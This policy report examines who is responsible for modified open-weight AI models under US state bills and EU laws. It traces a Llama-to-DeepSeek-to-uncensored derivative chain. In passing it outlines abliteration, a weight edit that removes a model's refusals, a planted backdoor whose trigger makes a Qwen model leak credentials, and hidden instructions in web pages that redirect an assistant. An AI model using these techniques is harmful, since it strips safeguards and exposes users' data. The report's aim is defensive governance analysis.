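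The clause on smaller fine-tunes was badly drafted. It counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost *more than* $10 million. Read literally, this excluded the most important case, a $200 fine-tune that removes a model's refusals. The legislature probably meant to count fine-tunes that cost $10 million or less. The testing procedure would still have had to cover the $200 fine-tune, because the bill's definition of a modification had no minimum cost.

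The bill also contained a marginal-risk test. A harm didn't count if it came from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from other sources, but those sources couldn't include other covered models or their derivatives. A developer therefore couldn't have excused its release by pointing to a rival's equally dangerous model if that model was also over the threshold. This would have limited developers' ability to use each open release as the baseline for the next.

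### Why open-source groups objected

Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI raised concerns about the bill's effect on open-source developers. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune that it would hold original developers responsible for misuse they couldn't predict in modified versions of their models. She argued that developers would respond by publishing less, and that the academics and small companies that depend on their models would lose the most.

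The critics had a point about control. A company can foresee that somebody will remove its model's refusals, but not that a stranger will merge the model with one released a year later. However, the bill required reasonable care, not the prevention of every harm, and it covered only very severe harms. Critics also worried that developers would have to be able to shut down copies they didn't control, but in the text in AGORA's archive, the shutdown duty applies only to models the developer controls.

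*Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* attributes to a critic named Ball the stronger claim that the bill would outlaw open models. It replies, about an earlier draft, that most open models are derivatives and would have had no requirements of their own. Someone who built on a large Llama model could leave the safety question to Meta. The bill's supporters wrote in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that a developer could publish the weights of any covered model after safety testing and reasonably concluding that the release was safe.

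Both sides were partly right. The bill would have spared nearly all hobbyists and small companies, and in 2024 even the largest Llama 3.1 model was trained with well under 10²⁶ operations. But for a covered model with enough knowledge to help with a biological weapon, a developer relying on refusal training could hardly have met the standard, because outsiders had already shown that they could remove refusals cheaply. The bill would in effect have banned that kind of release, which people who think the danger is real would consider its purpose.

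Others thought the law should target harmful uses rather than the technology. Pillsbury, a law firm, described the bill as part of a continuing debate over whether to regulate models and their developers or the applications people make. Punishing the user works when the police can find the user and the damage is limited, but it is much less useful if the misuse causes a pandemic.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. His objection also applies to derivatives, since a small model distilled from a large one can inherit some of its abilities.

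### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act left out

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes as a less strict successor to SB 1047. It took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. Developers must also report critical safety incidents and publish a report before they deploy a new frontier model. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they must also publish a report before deploying a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model.

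That last duty concerns the developer's own modifications. The threshold is again 10²⁶ operations, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting its work into stages.

The incidents that developers must report include unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). Open-weight licences normally authorise modification, so the clause fits a hacker who alters stolen or private weights better than someone who fine-tunes a public model.

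SB 53 requires a developer to consider whether its model could foreseeably contribute to a catastrophe, which might include one caused by a modified copy. A careful developer would therefore discuss modification in its framework. But the developer decides how to do so, and SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not ban releases that pose an unreasonable risk.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, counted a model distilled from another frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. This applied only to companies that had already spent over $100 million training frontier models, so it would have covered a large developer's smaller distilled models but not a start-up's distilled copy of a closed model.

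The final text of New York's RAISE Act doesn't cover distilled models as such. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and announced an agreement to amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, repealed and replaced the original article. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the new version uses California's definition of the models it covers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

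The amended text from the New York State Senate defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how it was made. A distilled model therefore counts only if its own training exceeds that threshold. Few distilled models will exceed it, because distillation is attractive for taking little compute.

Under the same definitions, a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Someone who fine-tunes another company's frontier model with 10²¹ operations does not become a frontier developer by doing so, even though the combined total is over the threshold.

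### One model under four laws

The model in the EU example was too small for any of the American laws to apply. The table below shows who would be responsible for a modified version of a model ten times larger, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million.

| Law | Fine-tune of 10²¹ operations (about $1,400) | Fine-tune of 5 × 10²⁵ (about $70 million) | Fine-tune of 1.5 × 10²⁶ (about $210 million) |
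|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Original developer, in its own risk assessment | Original developer, in its own risk assessment | Modifier |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Original developer | Modifier | Modifier |
| SB 53 | No clear duty on anyone | No clear duty on anyone | Modifier, through published reports |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No clear duty on anyone | No clear duty on anyone | Modifier, through published reports |

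The first column matters most, because hardly anybody spends $70 million fine-tuning another developer's model. In the cases it covers, the practical choice is to hold either the original developer or nobody responsible. Making the hobbyist responsible would achieve little, since people who upload uncensored models are often anonymous, and those who intend harm wouldn't file a report.

The original developer is the better party to hold responsible for changes it can foresee and test, such as removing refusals, fine-tuning on public data and compressing the weights to popular formats. Its duty can't reasonably extend to every later version. A law could instead specify a list of modifications and a budget, require the developer to test them before release, and have an outside evaluator check the work. The mandatory tests that Anthropic's chief executive proposed in July 2026 would need something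 like this for open-weight models. SB 1047's requirement to explain how the tests assess modifications would be a reasonable starting point if the cost clause were corrected.

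## How EU law treats open-source software: stewards and product liability

Two EU laws besides the AI Act bear on modified models, one on cybersecurity and one on compensation for defective products. They deal with a similar problem in ordinary software, where programmers publish code for free, companies build it into products they sell, and the programmers never see most of those products. Both laws place the main burden on the seller.

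### Stewards and manufacturers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, 2024) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network and is supplied in the course of a commercial activity. Supplying software free of charge can still be a commercial activity, for example if the supplier uses it as a platform for selling other services or demands personal data in return. A programmer who contributes code to someone else's open-source project has no duties under the Act.

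The Act creates a role between the volunteer and the seller, called the "open-source software steward". A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source products intended for commercial use and keeps them viable. Some software foundations qualify, as do some companies that publish open-source software without making money from it.

A steward has three duties:

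- It must write a security policy that encourages secure development and covers how developers fix vulnerabilities and share information about them.
- It must cooperate with national authorities and show them the policy on request.
- It must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, as far as it is involved in the development, and severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for that work.

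Authorities can't fine a steward for breaking any of these rules.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026. Most other duties, including those in the article on stewards, begin on 11 December 2027, so on a plain reading stewards don't have to report anything until then. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act, like its AI Act guidelines, isn't binding, as Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) points out.

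A manufacturer that builds open-source code into its product has many more duties. It must assess the product's security risks and check third-party components, including open-source ones whose makers have no duties under the Act. It can't sell a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and it must normally provide free security updates for at least five years. If it finds a flaw in an open-source component, it must fix the flaw in its own product, tell the component's maintainers, and share any fix it has written.

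### Who pays for a defective product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), lets injured people claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market from that date. It explicitly counts software as a product, but doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

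Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially counts as the manufacturer of the modified product. They can avoid liability by proving that the defect concerns a part the modification didn't affect.

Under the directive, a modification is substantial if the relevant product-safety rules define it as such. The Cyber Resilience Act defines it as a change that affects whether the product meets the security requirements or that alters its intended purpose. Where safety rules give no definition, a modification is substantial if it changed the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer hadn't foreseen in its risk assessment, and also created or increased a hazard.

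Neither definition depends on how much computing the modifier used, unlike the AI Act's one-third rule. This suits AI models better, because cheap changes can have large effects. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which most techniques for improving a finished model raised test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The drawback is that a modifier may not know whether it has increased a hazard, whereas it can calculate whether it has used a third of the original compute.

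### A company that sells a fine-tuned model

Suppose a German company sells a home-repair assistant for €5 a month. The program runs on the customer's laptop and searches the web for manuals. It uses an open-weight Qwen model that the company fine-tuned on ordinary repair conversations. The original model reliably warned people not to mix bleach with acidic cleaners, but the fine-tuning made this warning less consistent, as fine-tuning on harmless data can. A customer asks how to clear a drain, follows the answer and injures her lungs.

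She can claim against the company, which sold the product under its own name. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she was injured, and that the defect caused the injury. If she makes a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the defect. The court can also presume a defect that is likely but excessively difficult to prove. According to the explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), someone suing over an AI system doesn't need to explain the system's specific characteristics to show this difficulty.

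The company can't exclude liability in its terms of use, and a notice that the assistant can make mistakes doesn't make a defective product safe. It could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but researchers published evidence in 2023 that ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training.

Alibaba's liability depends on whether it released Qwen commercially. If it did not, the company alone is liable, even for faults already in the weights. If it did, Alibaba could be liable alongside the company for a defective component. In this case, Alibaba could argue that the original model gave the warning, so the defect arose later.

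The company also has to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements. If criminals hide instructions in online repair manuals that make the assistant send them customers' files, the company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another way to reduce the harm, and it must also warn the affected customers.

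This customer can bring the same claim against the company whether it fine-tuned the model itself or downloaded a version that a hobbyist had fine-tuned, and nobody has to identify the hobbyist. This is the most useful part of the software precedent for AI, since most people who use a modified model will probably get it as part of someone's product.

### Whether model weights count as free software

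The Cyber Resilience Act defines free and open-source software as software whose source code is openly shared and whose licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Apache 2.0, which OpenAI used for gpt-oss, meets the licence condition, but Llama's restrictive licence probably doesn't.

The first condition is harder to apply to model weights, because nobody can read or edit them as a programmer edits source code. The training code and data are closer to source code, but most developers withhold them. A court could decide that weights are close enough to source code because they are the form in which people modify a model. It could also decide that an open-weight model isn't free software, in which case its developer couldn't be a steward.

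The recitals of the Product Liability Directive treat companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers, but they do not count information as a product, such as the contents of an e-book or source code on its own. The repair assistant is clearly a product, but a bare file of weights is harder to classify because it does nothing until someone runs it with other software.

### Whether Meta and Alibaba release weights commercially

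Neither law applies to suppliers outside commercial activity, so for most developers this question matters more than the definition of free software.

Qwen and Muse Glimmer are free to download. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, how a developer financed its software does not affect whether the software counts as commercial. An open-source component that other manufacturers build into their products counts as commercial only if its original maker monetises it. A company could therefore argue that its free weights are separate from its paid services.

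The opposing argument is that free weights help sell paid services. Alibaba sells cloud computing and hosted access to Qwen models, and Meta has sold access to Muse Spark since July 2026. The Act mentions, as a sign of commercial activity, the intention to make money from other services through a software platform. The Product Liability Directive's recitals also treat products that a company gives away in a sponsoring campaign as commercial.

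The case for calling a release commercial seems strong when the developer sells hosted access to the same model, and weak when a non-profit such as EleutherAI publishes research models. Most large developers fall between the two. The directive applies only to products that reach the market on or after 9 December 2026, so no court has yet had to decide the question.

A commercial developer might still avoid liability for modified versions, because a manufacturer isn't liable for a defect that arose after it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, which includes modifications it authorised. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent to others connecting new components merely by leaving this possible or not prohibiting it. But an open licence expressly permits everyone to modify the model. A court would probably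 be reluctant to hold a developer liable for whatever strangers do with this permission, though the wording leaves room to argue that the licence authorises their modifications.

The definition of substantial modification also gives developers an odd incentive not to anticipate modifications. OpenAI removed the refusals from a copy of gpt-oss before release, so it foresaw that change in its risk assessment. Under a literal reading of the directive's fallback definition, someone who removes the refusals might therefore not count as a new manufacturer. A developer that had not considered this change could pass on responsibility more easily. A court could avoid this result by applying the broader test in the recitals, under which a change to the product's risk profile is enough to count as a substantial modification.

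### Flaws that nobody can patch

The Cyber Resilience Act assumes that developers can find and repair flaws. A bug in a web server is in particular lines of code, so once someone reports it, the maintainers can correct those lines and users can install the update. The Act requires manufacturers to deliver security fixes separately from new features where this is technically feasible.

If a model can be tricked into helping with a crime, there is no single faulty part for a maintainer to correct. The usual remedy is more training, which changes many weights at once and can affect unrelated behaviour. Nobody can list the inputs that will still trick the model afterwards. A new version of the base model also doesn't repair its derivatives, whose makers would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new weights to get the fix.

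A steward could sometimes partly repair popular derivatives by publishing safety vectors, the weight corrections described earlier, but modifiers would have to choose to apply them.

Some of a steward's duties would still make sense. A developer can publish an address for reporting flaws, document known failures, and tell hosts and authorities when criminals exploit one. It can also sign its files to defend against planted backdoors, which closely resemble ordinary software attacks and are well suited to the Act's methods.

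But a duty to support a model assumes that someone still maintains it. Software foundations maintain the same project for years, whereas AI developers tend to release a model and move on to the next. A company that stopped supporting its old models might no longer be their steward, even if people were still building on them.

The larger difference is in the kind of harm. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a vulnerability is a flaw in a product that an attacker can exploit. A model that writes malware for its owner may have no such flaw, since nobody is attacking the owner. The Product Liability Directive takes account of foreseeable use, but its recitals describe this as use that could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Building a weapon with a model isn't lawful, so the weapon's victims would struggle to show that the model was defective.

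The directive also covers only some kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. A woman whose neighbour uses an image model to make fake intimate pictures of her could claim for medically recognised psychological harm, but not for the invasion of privacy alone. She would still have to show that the model was defective.

### When the modifier is anonymous

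| What happens | Who is liable under the directive |
|---|---|
| A company sells an app built on an anonymous hobbyist's model | The company |
| Someone downloads the hobbyist's free model and follows dangerous advice | Probably nobody |
| A criminal uses the free model to injure a stranger | Probably nobody, though other laws apply to the criminal |

In the second and third cases, the hobbyist supplied the model outside commercial activity, so the directive wouldn't apply even if the police identified them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* similarly concludes that liability gives companies an incentive to be careful but doesn't address non-commercial misuse. Victims could still sue under national laws that require proof of fault, if they could find the person responsible.

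Sites that host free models are unlikely to be liable either. According to the directive's recitals, offering open-source software on a public repository doesn't by itself count as putting it on the market. But if a victim can't identify a responsible company in the EU, a commercial distributor becomes liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month. Some online marketplaces face the same rule. The directive lets member states compensate victims who have nobody to sue, but doesn't require them to.

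### Extending stewardship to AI models

Lawmakers could adapt these rules to open-weight models, for example by declaring that a company that publishes a model's weights is its steward, whether or not the release is commercial or the weights count as source code. The steward would have to keep a policy on modified versions, accept reports about them, and warn hosts when one proved dangerous. Most of this can happen only after release, so the policy would also need to cover testing foreseeable modifications beforehand.

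The exemption from fines would be hard to justify for a company of Meta's size. It makes sense for a foundation that depends on donations and might abandon a project if it faced a large fine. Lawmakers could make model stewards with large revenues liable to fines and keep the exemption for universities and non-profits. Otherwise, a large developer might welcome the steward role as a lighter substitute for its existing duties under the AI Act.

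A broad definition of "steward" could also cover organisations that do very little. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* lists this among industry's unresolved concerns about the existing steward role, because the Commission didn't clarify that groups giving only incidental support are exempt. A university that lent computing time to a model project could be similarly unsure whether it was covered.

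The Cyber Resilience Act also allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes to check the security of open-source software. Developers, users or other third parties could start or pay for these checks. A similar programme for AI models would let a company that relies on a popular modified version pay for a safety test and share the result. Hobbyists would not have to pay, but people who upload uncensored variants would have no reason to take part.

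Lawmakers could also borrow the rule for distributors and make a host liable for a dangerous model if it couldn't identify the uploader. This would deal with anonymity directly, but it would also end legitimate anonymous research on these sites, and people could avoid the rule by sharing files elsewhere.

Williams and colleagues expect that governments will need to require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, and think rules for modifiers may also be justified where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They point out that a modifier may know little about how the original model was made, and a steward could share that information. Stewardship is much less suited to deciding whether a developer should publish a dangerous model, because the software rules rely on being able to fix a product after release.

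## One derivative traced through its makers

Safety evidence gets lost as different people modify a model. One chain of modified models begins with one of Meta's Llama models and ends with a company selling access to a version altered to stop it refusing requests.

### The chain

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 in several sizes, including one with 8 billion weights. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B alongside R1 (Willison, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 and exploring DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*). DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning the small Llama on R1's answers, so its starting weights came from Meta and its way of reasoning from R1.

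Someone using the account name huihui-ai then removed the model's refusals and uploaded the result to Hugging Face as *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-abliterated*. The uploader names DeepSeek's model as the parent, and Hugging Face lists 154 fine-tuned versions of that parent. Featherless, a company that runs open models for customers, lists the modified model as *huihui-ai/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-abliterated* and offers it at 8 bits per weight, half the precision of the uploaded file.

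Companies disagree about which Llama model DeepSeek started from. DeepSeek's description, which Novita AI reproduces, lists the base version, which Meta had not trained as a chat assistant. NVIDIA's *deepseek-r1-distill-llama-8b*, a page offering the model as a ready-to-run package, lists the chat version, as does OpenRouter. DeepSeek is more likely to be right about its own model. If so, the model it started from never had Meta's refusal training. If the others are right, it did, but DeepSeek's fine-tuning on R1's answers may have weakened that training. Researchers have found that such fine-tuning made another safety-trained Llama less safe.

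The licence changes too. DeepSeek labelled the model with the MIT licence, which doesn't include Meta's acceptable-use rules. Unsloth AI's re-upload of the same model, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B*, is listed under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, and NVIDIA lists both licences.

### What each maker published

Meta concluded from studies of the 70- and 405-billion-weight models that Llama 3 added little risk of a chemical or biological attack. It also expected deployers to add filters and follow its use policy. A smaller model would probably help an attacker less, so Meta's conclusion was reasonable for the 8-billion-weight model as released. But DeepSeek's training changed what the model could do and how it answered, so Meta's results are weak evidence about the distilled version.

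DeepSeek published capability scores for that version, including about 50% on a hard school maths competition. Its later safety report covered R1, a model more than 80 times larger, but not the distilled models. The report advised companies offering R1 to add a filter.

huihui-ai reported no safety tests. The uploader called the method a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation", gave a command for downloading a copy from Ollama, another site for sharing models, and asked for donations in bitcoin. The method, abliteration, usually involves comparing a model's internal signals on harmful and harmless requests, then editing the weights to suppress the difference. Abliteration makes any earlier measurement of the model's refusals useless. The uploader advised people whose copy still refused to give it an example question first, but didn't measure how often it refused.

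As of that page, people had made 36 merges, 16 quantized copies and one fine-tuned model from this variant. Another account, stepenZEN, published a separate uncensored version, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B-Abliterated*, with a description of only 153 bytes, or about two lines of text.

Featherless' *huihui-ai/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B-abliterated* (2025) dates the uncensored variant of the same family's 70-billion-weight model to 27 January, a week after DeepSeek's release. In a Hugging Face listing from early 2025, one quantized copy of that variant had 39,700 downloads, compared with 4,290 for the full-precision files. A test of only the full-precision files would therefore have missed the version with most of the downloads.

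TensorBlock offers several compressed copies of *huihui-ai/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B-abliterated* and describes them by size and loss of quality. The smallest is about 26 gigabytes, which works out to roughly 3 bits per weight. In tests of other models, trustworthiness fell significantly at that precision.

Some chains have another company in the middle. The AI search company Perplexity retrained the 70-billion-weight distilled model to give "unbiased, accurate, and factual information". huihui_ai offers an uncensored 8-bit version of Perplexity's model, called *perplexity-ai-r1-abliterated*. Anything Perplexity established about its model's refusals would no longer apply to that copy.

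The table covers the 8-billion-weight chain, except for TensorBlock, which compressed the larger variant.

| Party | Claim made | Version tested for safety | Versions not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Releasing Llama 3 carries a low risk of increasing chemical or biological attacks | Llama 3 with 70 and 405 billion weights | The 8-billion-weight model and its derivatives |
| DeepSeek | R1's built-in safety is moderate; services should add a filter | R1, with and without DeepSeek's filter | The distilled Llama model and its derivatives |
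| huihui-ai | None about safety | None | The uncensored variant and the 53 models listed as made from it |
| TensorBlock | Smaller files lose quality | None given | The compressed copies |
| Hugging Face | Scanned files are "Safe" | Files, for malicious code | The behaviour of any model in the chain |
| Featherless | The variant avoids typical refusals | None given | The 8-bit version that customers use |

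Hugging Face marks the description file for stepenZEN's uncensored model "Safe", which is easy to misread because the scan checks for harmful code, not for what the model will help people do.

These gaps probably did little damage here, because an 8-billion-weight model from 2025 has limited knowledge of dangerous subjects. They would matter far more in a chain starting from Kimi K3 or a later model with similar hacking ability.

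### Asking the deployer for the argument

Many people in the industry think that the company using a model should show that the model is safe. The company knows what the model is for, chooses who can use it, and can put filters around it. Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation argued in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that businesses have to secure the systems they deploy, whether the model is open or closed.

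Microsoft and NVIDIA explained how to do this in a joint paper in October 2026. Scovetta (2026) introduced the paper on Microsoft's security blog, in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, as a shared set of risk definitions, evaluations and controls. According to Help Net Security, the paper sorts the risks into five categories and 30 more specific types, and advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior".

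A company establishes provenance by confirming that the file it received is the one the developer published. The developer can sign the file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if even one weight has changed. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording an unsigned model's integrity as an open risk.

The order matters because behavioural tests can miss a planted fault. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, using a public dataset and a rented graphics card. When the researchers ran the model in a coding tool, the trigger made it disclose a project's credentials. A company could test such a model for weeks without including the trigger, but a signature check would immediately show that the file wasn't Alibaba's.

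Suppose a bank wants to use DeepSeek's distilled Llama to summarise documents. Following the guidance, it would confirm that its copy matches DeepSeek's, read both licences, and ask which Llama model DeepSeek started from. It would then test the exact quantized copy it planned to run, with its own filters on, and watch for newly discovered faults. It would also restrict access and have staff check the output. The bank could then make a sound safety case for summarising its own documents.

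A signature doesn't show that anyone tested the model, though. If huihui-ai signed the uncensored variant, the signature would be valid, but it would prove only that the file came from whoever held huihui-ai's key.

The guidance suits known companies using known models, and more companies fit that description every month. Cybernews reports that Revolut, a European bank, moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%, and that the German software company SAP replaced some of its most expensive models with open-weight ones. Such companies have customers they could lose and staff who can run the tests.

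Someone who downloads the uncensored variant to a laptop is also a deployer, but nobody can expect a person planning a crime to write a safety case, and other people are unlikely to notice the misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with Anthropic's discovery in September 2026 that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic found and banned those accounts partly because its models run on a system it oversees.

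Deployers can't vouch for other people's copies, either. Featherless' *nguyenthilaitrieulong/DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B-abliterated* (2026) dates another account's uncensored version of the 70-billion-weight model to August 2026, more than 18 months after DeepSeek's release. A bank that had thoroughly tested DeepSeek's original would have no control over this version and no reason to know about it. The bank would also have little reason to test whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, since its staff only need summaries.

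Companies that supply models to other companies can pass on the work of showing that the models are safe. NVIDIA publishes no safety results for the distilled Llama. It calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility" and asks developers to work with their own model teams to address unforeseen misuse. This is reasonable advice for a bank, but it leaves the customer to produce safety evidence that Meta, DeepSeek and NVIDIA have not provided.

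### Staged release

Upstream developers have the most influence before they publish the weights. They can offer a model first to chosen testers and then through a hosted service, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. The UK AI Security Institute recommends monitoring how people use the model at each stage. In the R1 family, uncensoring took a week, so watching for problems only after publication would have given DeepSeek almost no time to react.

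A developer can also get an early look at derivatives by hosting the model before releasing its weights. Casper and colleagues discuss letting customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, with no restrictions on training data, to see what people would do with open weights. They argue that malicious users would have little reason to disguise their data, because nothing would block it. Some would probably wait for the weights anyway, since the service could still keep records.

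A developer can withhold part of a model by running some layers on its own servers and letting customers run the rest, but the two must then communicate at every step, which slows the model down. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the hidden part, and can do so easily when it is small. A model can also be encrypted so that it runs without being readable, but according to Casper and colleagues this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights. Even if the limit were 100 million, the 8-billion-weight Llama would be more than 80 times too large.

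In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel propose stricter conditions for more capable models, with some weights available only to verified users for approved purposes. One careless or dishonest user could defeat this restriction by leaking the weights, as the leak of the first LLaMA showed.

The evidence for staged release mostly concerns testing. Z.AI let security partners examine GLM-5.3 before publishing it, and the British and American institutes measured Kimi K3's hacking ability before its weights came out. Nobody has shown how much misuse either delay prevented. The developer also loses time, and a competitor may publish a similar model first.

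### Testing popular derivatives

After release, hosts and developers could regularly test the most downloaded derivatives. They could test how all 154 fine-tuned versions of DeepSeek's distilled Llama answer harmful requests for about $460 in total, assuming an hour per model at $3 per chip-hour. Fine-tuning each one to estimate its worst case would cost far more.

A sample should include quantized copies, which can get many more downloads than their originals, and models with innocent descriptions. Testing a customer-service model for refusals could reveal damage its maker hadn't noticed, while the same test on huihui-ai's variant would mostly confirm its label. For openly uncensored models, a test of dangerous abilities would be more useful.

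Better tools are becoming available. In December 2026 NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a free set of tests and training methods that it developed with Microsoft, Hugging Face and other companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that the company Artificial Analysis now uses NVIDIA and Microsoft's risk definitions in a public safety index, which tests models on both harmful and legitimate requests. Extending such an index to popular derivatives would give companies like the bank some evidence before they start their own tests.

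Casper and colleagues note that sites such as Hugging Face can struggle to find and remove models that break their existing rules. Removing a model from one service can also leave copies on others. SiliconFlow now marks DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B as deprecated on its own service, but copies remain available elsewhere.

### Tracing a model's origin

In this chain the uploaders named each parent, but other uploaders leave the parent field blank or fill it in incorrectly. Cisco released a free tool in 2026 that compares two models' weights and structure to estimate whether they are related. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that the tool misclassified 4 of 111 pairs. It correctly classified Llama 2 and open_llama, an independent reproduction of Llama, as unrelated. The errors involved extreme changes, such as distilling a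 12-layer model into a 4-layer one with layers half as wide.

The tool should link the distilled Llama to Meta's model but not to its other parent, R1, because R1 contributed no weights.

The company name on a model doesn't reliably show where the model came from, either. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* notes that, according to public documentation, some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models started from Alibaba's Qwen weights. Cisco's researchers combined weight comparisons with fingerprints of how models behave, which might help when comparing weights alone fails.

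Developers could also put a watermark, a hidden identifying pattern, into the weights. If a developer gave each tester in a staged release a differently marked copy, it might be able to trace a leaked file to the leaker. Marks that depend on special software for generating text are useless here because users can switch that software off, and more robust marks are harder to hide. Cryptographic records of training could also let a company prove how it trained a model without revealing everything about the process.

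Tracing takes little computing power. Cisco's tool runs on ordinary processors and stores what it extracts from each model for later comparisons. But a host would need a very low rate of false matches. If it compared each upload with the roughly 1,500 main open language models, one false match per 1,000 comparisons would wrongly link an average upload to one or two of them. 111 pairs are too few to rule out that rate.

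The UK AI Security Institute considers tracing useful even though people can evade it with some effort, and compares it to fingerprinting in criminal investigations. It thinks the main barrier is getting hosting sites to build in tracing. If they did, a bad test result for DeepSeek's distilled Llama could trigger a warning on all its traceable descendants, including those whose uploaders never mentioned DeepSeek.
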